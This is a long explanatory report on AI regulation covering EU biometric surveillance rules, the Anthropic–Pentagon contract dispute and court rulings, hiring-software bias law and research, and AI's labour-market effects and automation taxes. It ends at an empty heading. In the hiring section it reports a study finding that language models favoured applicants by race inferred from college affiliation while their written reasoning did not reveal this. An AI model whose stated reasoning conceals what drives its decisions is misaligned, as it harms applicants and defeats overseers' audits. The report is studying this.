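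The other prohibition stops police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. It does not cover unlocking a phone or matching a traveller to a passport, where the system checks one person against one record. It also does not cover a shop scanning its customers for known thieves, which remains a matter for data protection law.

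Member states can pass laws that allow live identification for three purposes:

- finding suspects in 16 kinds of very serious crime
- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a threat to life or a terrorist attack

Police can use the exceptions only if such a national law exists, and they need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority, who must find it necessary and proportionate. If a child disappears from a railway station and there is no time to get approval first, police can start using the system and request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must delete everything the system collected and produced. They must also notify the data protection authority and the regulator that supervises AI systems.

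The EU's AI Act does not prohibit using facial recognition to search recorded footage. Police need authorisation to identify a suspect this way, but the European Commission describes authorisation as a condition of use, and the requirement is one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. Identifying protesters an hour after a march could discourage protest nearly as much as identifying them on the spot.

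Hungary became the most prominent early test of this distinction. In March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attending was only a minor offence. Digital rights groups argued that the Hungarian system could match images so quickly that it counted as real-time identification, and a minor offence falls well outside the Act's list of serious crimes. The government's best defence was that police would compare still images afterwards. The march went ahead that June with a very large crowd, before any European authority had ruled on whether this use of facial recognition was legal. Police later said they would not penalise participants.

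### The national security exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company operates them. EU treaties leave national security to member states, so their governments would have been unlikely to accept the Act without this exemption.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose. The prohibition applies when police use a camera network to look for shoplifters, but not when an intelligence service runs an identical network only to look for foreign spies. If the service later shares its matches with police, it should lose the exemption for that use, but outsiders may never find out. Other laws still apply. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police identified with facial recognition, though the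 ruling came after the authorities had arrested and convicted him.

### The police case for live cameras

Police forces argue that the technology works well and that a ban protects criminals. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU, reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or domestic violence, and officers might otherwise have taken months to find them.

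These results make it hard to argue that live facial recognition is too inaccurate to use. They are weaker evidence of how many of those people police would have caught anyway. Cameras scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but the pattern deserves attention. The European Commission warns that even a 0.1% error rate matters in a crowded station, although London reported a rate hundreds of times lower.

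Searches of stored photographs can perform much worse than live facial recognition. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported tests of the algorithm that police used to search their national database. At one setting, it returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The EU places its strictest rule on live cameras, although searches of stored photographs may carry a greater risk of accusing the wrong person.

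Making facial recognition more accurate does not answer the privacy objection, because a more accurate system also keeps a fuller record of where people go. The best argument for the EU's approach is that it lets police use live facial recognition to search for an abducted child but requires someone outside the police to agree. The argument is weaker for the many arrests in London that would fall outside the EU's 16 listed crimes, and police can reasonably say that Europeans are giving up some safety for privacy.

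### Anthropic's two limits

The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU's bans. In early 2026, the most visible attempt to restrict the federal government's AI surveillance was made through a supplier's contract.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company had relaxed most of its usage policy for the Pentagon. The company permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets itself.

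Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause.

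On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat contradicted the first by treating Claude as essential rather than too dangerous to use.

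Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March and relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

### Opposite rulings

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
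| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies heavily on the government's own documents. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page Pentagon memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and blocked the wider bans, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

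The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a refusal denies the government some of the product's function. On this reading, the statute applies even if Anthropic means well, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

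The two courts were reading different definitions of "supply chain risk", so they disagree less about its meaning than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower definition. They do disagree about free speech. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. The email and the threat to compel supply fit Lin's account better, since an official who feared sabotage would hardly be close to signing a new contract.

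The majority's reading of the 2018 law is also very broad. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could designate any of these developers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts like sabotage, which appears beside it in the statute. She did not think Congress meant to cover a company that openly enforces its terms.

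For now, Anthropic's victory in California does not restore Claude to the Pentagon's systems, because the designation under the 2018 law is separate and still applies. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

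### Whether a contract can stand in for law

The government's main argument is about who decides how the military operates, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses.

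This concern has some basis. A Pentagon official testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and the next supplier's principles may be worse. For example, a company with large investments in a foreign country might write terms that protect that country's government from American intelligence.

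But a contractual limit gives an AI company little power to block the uses it prohibits. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic could train differently. However, the Pentagon tests each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much.

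The contract gave Americans little protection. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist. The people under surveillance were not parties to the contract and could not have sued to enforce it. The limits also covered only one supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others who had never raised such concerns.

Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's term could still have restricted the Pentagon, because American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant and maintain that this is lawful. An AI model could link millions of such records to names, visits and relationships, and "any lawful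 use" would allow this even though most people would call the result mass surveillance.

Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. A claim that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets is a warning about the product's limits, and a buyer should listen to it as it would to a manufacturer's warning about how much a crane can lift. How far the state may watch its citizens is mostly a political question, and Congress has a special authority to answer it that a company lacks. A statute would also bind every agency and supplier, and could let people who are wrongly watched go to court.

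Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can at least delay a harmful use and make the disagreement public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal much more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon agreement of up to $200 million. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking being designated a national security threat.

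## Anti-discrimination rules for hiring software

Lawmakers have tried several ways to stop hiring software from disadvantaging protected groups. New York City makes employers publish bias audits, and California has limited automated firing. Colorado passed a duty of care but repealed it before it took effect. The EU has the most detailed rules but has postponed them to December 2027. Job applicants are also suing the software company Workday. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures reduces discrimination, partly because privacy law restricts the data needed to measure it.

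### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor to test the tool each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day.

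The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible disparate impact and warrants a closer look. The software would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

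Auditors must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio measures a difference in outcomes but not its cause. The men in the example might have had more relevant experience, or the software might have penalised career breaks. A high ratio also does not show that a tool chooses suitable applicants, since one that picked them at random would score close to 1.

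Sample size also matters. If the software selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a gap that large would arise by chance nearly half the time. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, it would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem completely. Suppose the tool screens for two jobs:

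| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 25 of 50 (50%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Job B | 15 of 150 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Both jobs | 40 of 200 (20%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

Women have a ratio of 0.6 in each job, but they do better than men in the pooled figures because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. The lowest ratio in the published audit would be 0.83, for men, so the tool would appear to pass.

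The audits also leave out age and disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

### Few audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

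The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. If an employer decides that its recruiters give a score slightly less weight than an interview, it need not publish an audit, and no outsider can check that decision. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since an AI developer first judges whether an incident is reportable.

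Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help applicants win a much larger lawsuit. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That may mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results may have withheld them.

New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never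 reached the responsible department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. That refusal undermines much of what it accepted, because applicants can hardly complain about software that employers have not disclosed.

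### Experiments on language models

Published audits reveal little about bias, so experiments provide better evidence. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several leading language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to decide which applicants to interview. They varied cues to race and sex, such as names, and compared the interview rates.

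Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models could also infer race from a college affiliation, and their written reasoning did not reveal this.

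Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a different result when they tested models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description. These models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the type of model and how an employer sets it up, which is a good reason to audit each tool as the employer uses it.

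Karvonen and Marks also found a promising remedy, which is to locate the patterns inside a model that correspond to race and sex and neutralise them. This usually cut the gap to below 1%. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a closed model would depend on the vendor to make this change.

### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

Colorado tried to make companies prevent bias as well as measure it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including employers, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer that found a ratio of 0.67 would have had to investigate the cause. If it ignored the result, the state's attorney general could have sued it.

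The Act never took effect. Lawmakers delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, and after a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The original sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

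Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new law as focusing on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and the requirement for impact assessments. It will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

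Companies had a fair complaint about the old law, since "reasonable care" gives a small employer little idea of which tests to run. Courts have had a long time to work out what equally vague standards mean for doctors and drivers. The new law has a different weakness, which is that it relies on individuals to detect a problem that shows up only when groups are compared. A woman whom the software rejects can ask for a human review, but she can't see that it selects women at two-thirds the rate of men.

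### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that every company rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. The plaintiffs' theory, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, is that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer similar people. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess only qualifications.

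The first question in the case against Workday was whether a software vendor can be sued for discrimination in hiring. Judge Rita Lin found no support for calling Workday an employment agency, since it does not recruit candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), because employers had plausibly handed over their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. This matters because New York's law places duties only on employers, while vendors usually control the model and its training data.

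Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), HR Dive (2026) and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describe Lin's main rulings since then.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join a nationwide age discrimination claim |
| March 6, 2026 | Federal age discrimination law protects applicants from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts have held that it does not |
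| June 22, 2026 | California law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The plaintiffs can also argue that gaps in employment serve as a proxy for disability |

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Employers choose which features to switch on, and only 112 of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features. Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer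 had enabled a disputed feature.

Rejections alone, including Mobley's, prove very little about whether the software is unfair. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers. With around 13 applications for every offer, most applicants would report a rejection even if the software were fair. A useful test would compare how often employers advance each group with the features on and off.

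Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes, individuals can still sue, but few could afford the statistical experts that a disparate impact claim requires. One clear advantage of liability over New York's audits is that a court can order a company to hand over its data, but lawsuits are slow. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

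### The federal retreat

Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, so the case depends on disparate impact. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing that doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley's case in 2024, told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone.

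Trump's order argues that the doctrine treats unequal outcomes as proof of discrimination, even when nobody intended to discriminate. It also argues that employers protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race, and that this is itself discriminatory and undermines hiring on merit.

The concern about balancing has some basis. A vendor worried about a ratio of 0.67 might adjust its model until the figure reaches 0.8, without asking whether the original criteria were sound. But a 1991 federal law already forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. The order also overstates how easily applicants win. Under the main federal employment discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant must then identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused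 to adopt.

Requiring proof of intent would also work poorly for software, because a model can disadvantage women without anyone intending it. If the law punished only deliberate discrimination, companies would have little reason to check their models for unintended bias.

The order cannot repeal the doctrine, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. States can also enforce their own rules, and California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring decisions have applied since October 2025. But private lawsuits are a weak substitute for enforcement by a federal agency. They are rare, which Claims Journal attributes partly to applicants not knowing that an employer used AI.

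### Human review of automated decisions

California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, limits how far employers can rely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but it does not cover hiring. An earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have required notices to job applicants too, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025).

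From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires a person to corroborate any decision that relies primarily on such a system. That person can use either the data behind the system's result or other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. Suppose a delivery company's software marks a driver for dismissal because of slow deliveries, and the reviewer finds that roadworks had closed half the route. The company can't use the software's result. When it does dismiss someone relying primarily on the software, it must say so in writing and, if asked, describe the data about that person that the system used.

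The penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can also award damages. The rule on evidence may matter more, because once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's chamber of commerce opposed the bill, arguing that its broad definitions would create compliance problems.

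The same rule would be much harder to apply to hiring. If software rejects 950 of 1,000 applicants for a job, a recruiter who spends three minutes checking each rejection needs more than 47 hours. The GDPR restricts fully automated hiring decisions in the EU, but an employer can avoid that restriction by having a person take a meaningful part in the decision.

Human reviewers may not correct a biased tool either. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The setting was artificial, but the result points to a weakness in SB 947. The bill lets a reviewer corroborate a decision using only the data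 the system used, and a reviewer who looks at nothing else has little reason to disagree with the system.

### The EU's postponed duties

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The vendor must examine the training data for bias, manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep logs, and tell candidates it is using the system. Rejected candidates can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models.

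These rules avoid some of New York's mistakes. They cover vendors as well as employers, and a company can't escape them by giving the software's score a little less weight, because a system listed as high-risk always keeps that status if it profiles people. Their main weakness is that vendors of hiring software check their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU moved the date to December 2027. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason for some delay, since Colorado's experience shows how vulnerable a vague duty can be. But the delay hurts people who apply for jobs in the meantime. Older discrimination law still protects them, but they have to discover the discrimination themselves. Systems already on the market before the new date will also be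 exempt from most of the duties until their vendors significantly change the design.

### The data needed to find bias

Calculating an impact ratio for real applicants requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over contained no ages. Employers have a sensible reason not to ask applicants their age, since the question can look like evidence of discrimination, but age discrimination is harder to prove without that information.

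The EU's GDPR has strict rules on sensitive data, which cover ethnicity and, as health data, disability. Sex and age fall under the ordinary rules, so an employer can usually test for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority. Asking applicants for consent is only a partial solution, because regulators doubt that someone who wants a job feels free to refuse, and the people who decline may differ from those who answer.

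American analysts often estimate a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood instead, but these estimates contain errors and create a sensitive record that the person never agreed to. New York City tells its auditors not to use inferred data. SB 947 bars employers from using automated decision systems to infer a worker's protected status, and a court might apply that even to a company checking whether its dismissals are fair. Tests with invented applicants, like Karvonen and Marks's, avoid using anyone's personal data. They can detect a model that reacts to names, but may miss one that penalises patterns found among real applicants, such as employment gaps that follow an illness.

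The AI Act therefore made an exception. As adopted in 2024, it lets vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary", under these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- the vendor limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the vendor documents it
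- no other party receives or sees the data
- the vendor deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- the vendor records why it needed the data

Some of these safeguards make testing harder. The exception covers vendors, but employers usually hold the data on real applicants. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also exclude independent auditors.

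In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to employers and other users, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. It also wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim but asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test and to limit the wider exception to cases where bias could do serious harm. Parliament and the member states restored "strictly" in their negotiating positions and kept it in the agreement they reached in May 2026.

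Privacy advocates have good reason to worry about a wider exception. A list of applicants' ethnicities and disabilities could do great damage if it leaked or if a future government demanded it, and a company could cite bias testing to justify collecting almost anything. Supporters reply that removing ethnicity from the data does not stop a model from discriminating, because postcodes, schools and names can indicate ethnicity. A company that never collects data on ethnicity can't find out whether this is happening.

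The supporters have the stronger argument on hiring software, because a biased tool can shut people out of jobs at hundreds of employers at once, and the test data can be a temporary sample. Their argument is much weaker for something like a music recommender, where bias does little harm but the sensitive records would be just as dangerous. The stricter test lets regulators treat the two differently. But the exception only permits companies to use this data, and until December 2027 the AI Act will not require vendors of hiring software to look for bias.

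## Taxing automation and sharing its gains

Several members of the US Congress have proposed bills to tax AI and spend the money on jobs, public services or cash payments, but none has become law. Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested similar ideas. So far AI has had little measurable effect on total employment or pay, although employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to it. The proposals are therefore mostly meant to protect people from losses that may come later.

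### What AI has done to jobs and pay

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much a language model could take over or speed up the work.

From ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people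 mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

Total employment in the sample still grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline among young workers. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may mainly affect the kind of work that graduates do.

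Denmark allows a more direct test because researchers there know which workplaces adopted AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users. Their estimates of the effect were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. One likely reason is that 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks. Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations fell too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline.

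Neither study finds an effect on pay, and both find fewer young people in exposed jobs, but they differ on whether AI is responsible. The Danish data end in December 2024, when AI could do much less, and the US gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't can also miss an effect on both, for example if a firm without AI stops hiring because it is losing customers to a firm that has it.

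Other evidence from 2026 makes AI a less certain explanation. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public US data to compare young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries. By late 2025, young people's relative employment had fallen by about 16%. The same measure fell by 15% to 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, well before generative AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they apparently did not. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of job advertisements in highly exposed occupations, which found that junior and senior postings had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

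Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 and found none, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a café job is missing from the exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

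Together, the studies suggest that AI may be making it harder to start some office careers in the United States. They do not show that it has reduced overall employment or pay. Labour's share of income in US non-farm private business fell long before chatbots, from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017, so other causes matter too.

### Gaps between countries

AI could also widen inequality between countries, though most of the evidence concerns exposure to AI and its use rather than incomes. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Workers in rich countries therefore face more disruption, but their employers can gain more.

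Countries differ much more in their use of AI than in their exposure to it. In Anthropic's data from August 2025, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. Claude is only one product, and use elsewhere may have grown since, but the gap is too large to be explained by a preference for other chatbots.

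Most of the tax proposals would do nothing about inequality between countries. If the United States taxes OpenAI and pays the money to Americans, a Kenyan clerk who loses work to ChatGPT gets nothing, and Kenya has few ways to tax a company whose profits and offices are abroad. A tax collected where customers buy AI services would suit such countries better, because it does not depend on where the company is based. But governments that tax American technology companies risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

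### How taxes can favour machines

Suppose a firm can pay a worker 100 to do a task or pay 110 for a machine to do it. The government then adds a 28% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines, and the firm bears both in full.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 100 | 110 |
| Tax | 28 | 5.5 |
| Cost to the firm | 128 | 115.5 |

The firm now saves 12.5 by automating, although the machine uses 10 more in real resources than the worker. Government revenue falls from 28 to 5.5. At these rates, a firm would choose any machine that costs up to about 22% more than the worker before tax (128 ÷ 1.05 = 121.9).

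*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the US taxes labour more heavily than the equipment and software that can replace it. The effective tax rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation rules, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

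In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, which would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. If Congress could not change the main rates, a separate automation tax of about 10% would raise employment by 1.1% and the labour share by 1.9 points. The automation tax works because the least worthwhile automation saves society very little, while the workers it displaces lose a lot.

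These estimates describe the economy before generative AI, and they depend on capital responding to taxes about as much as labour does. Lawrence Katz, an economist who commented on the paper, suspected that capital responds more because it can move abroad. If so, the best tax on capital would be lower. The bias probably remains. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that US data centres can still deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately.

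### The main proposals

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes taxes on everything from data centres' water to robotaxis. Most of the political debate is about a few types of tax and how to spend the proceeds.

| Measure | Who pays | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Employers that automate | Automation, including the useful kind | Relabel the equipment |
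| Token tax | AI companies, and customers through higher prices | Using AI | Run a free model privately or abroad |
| Higher capital taxes | Investors and profitable companies | Saving and investment | Delay selling assets, or move profits abroad |
| Wealth fund paid for in shares | Existing shareholders | Founding and financing AI companies | Stay below the size threshold, or move abroad |
| Cash transfers | Whoever pays the tax behind them | Some paid work | Depends on that tax |

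#### Robot taxes

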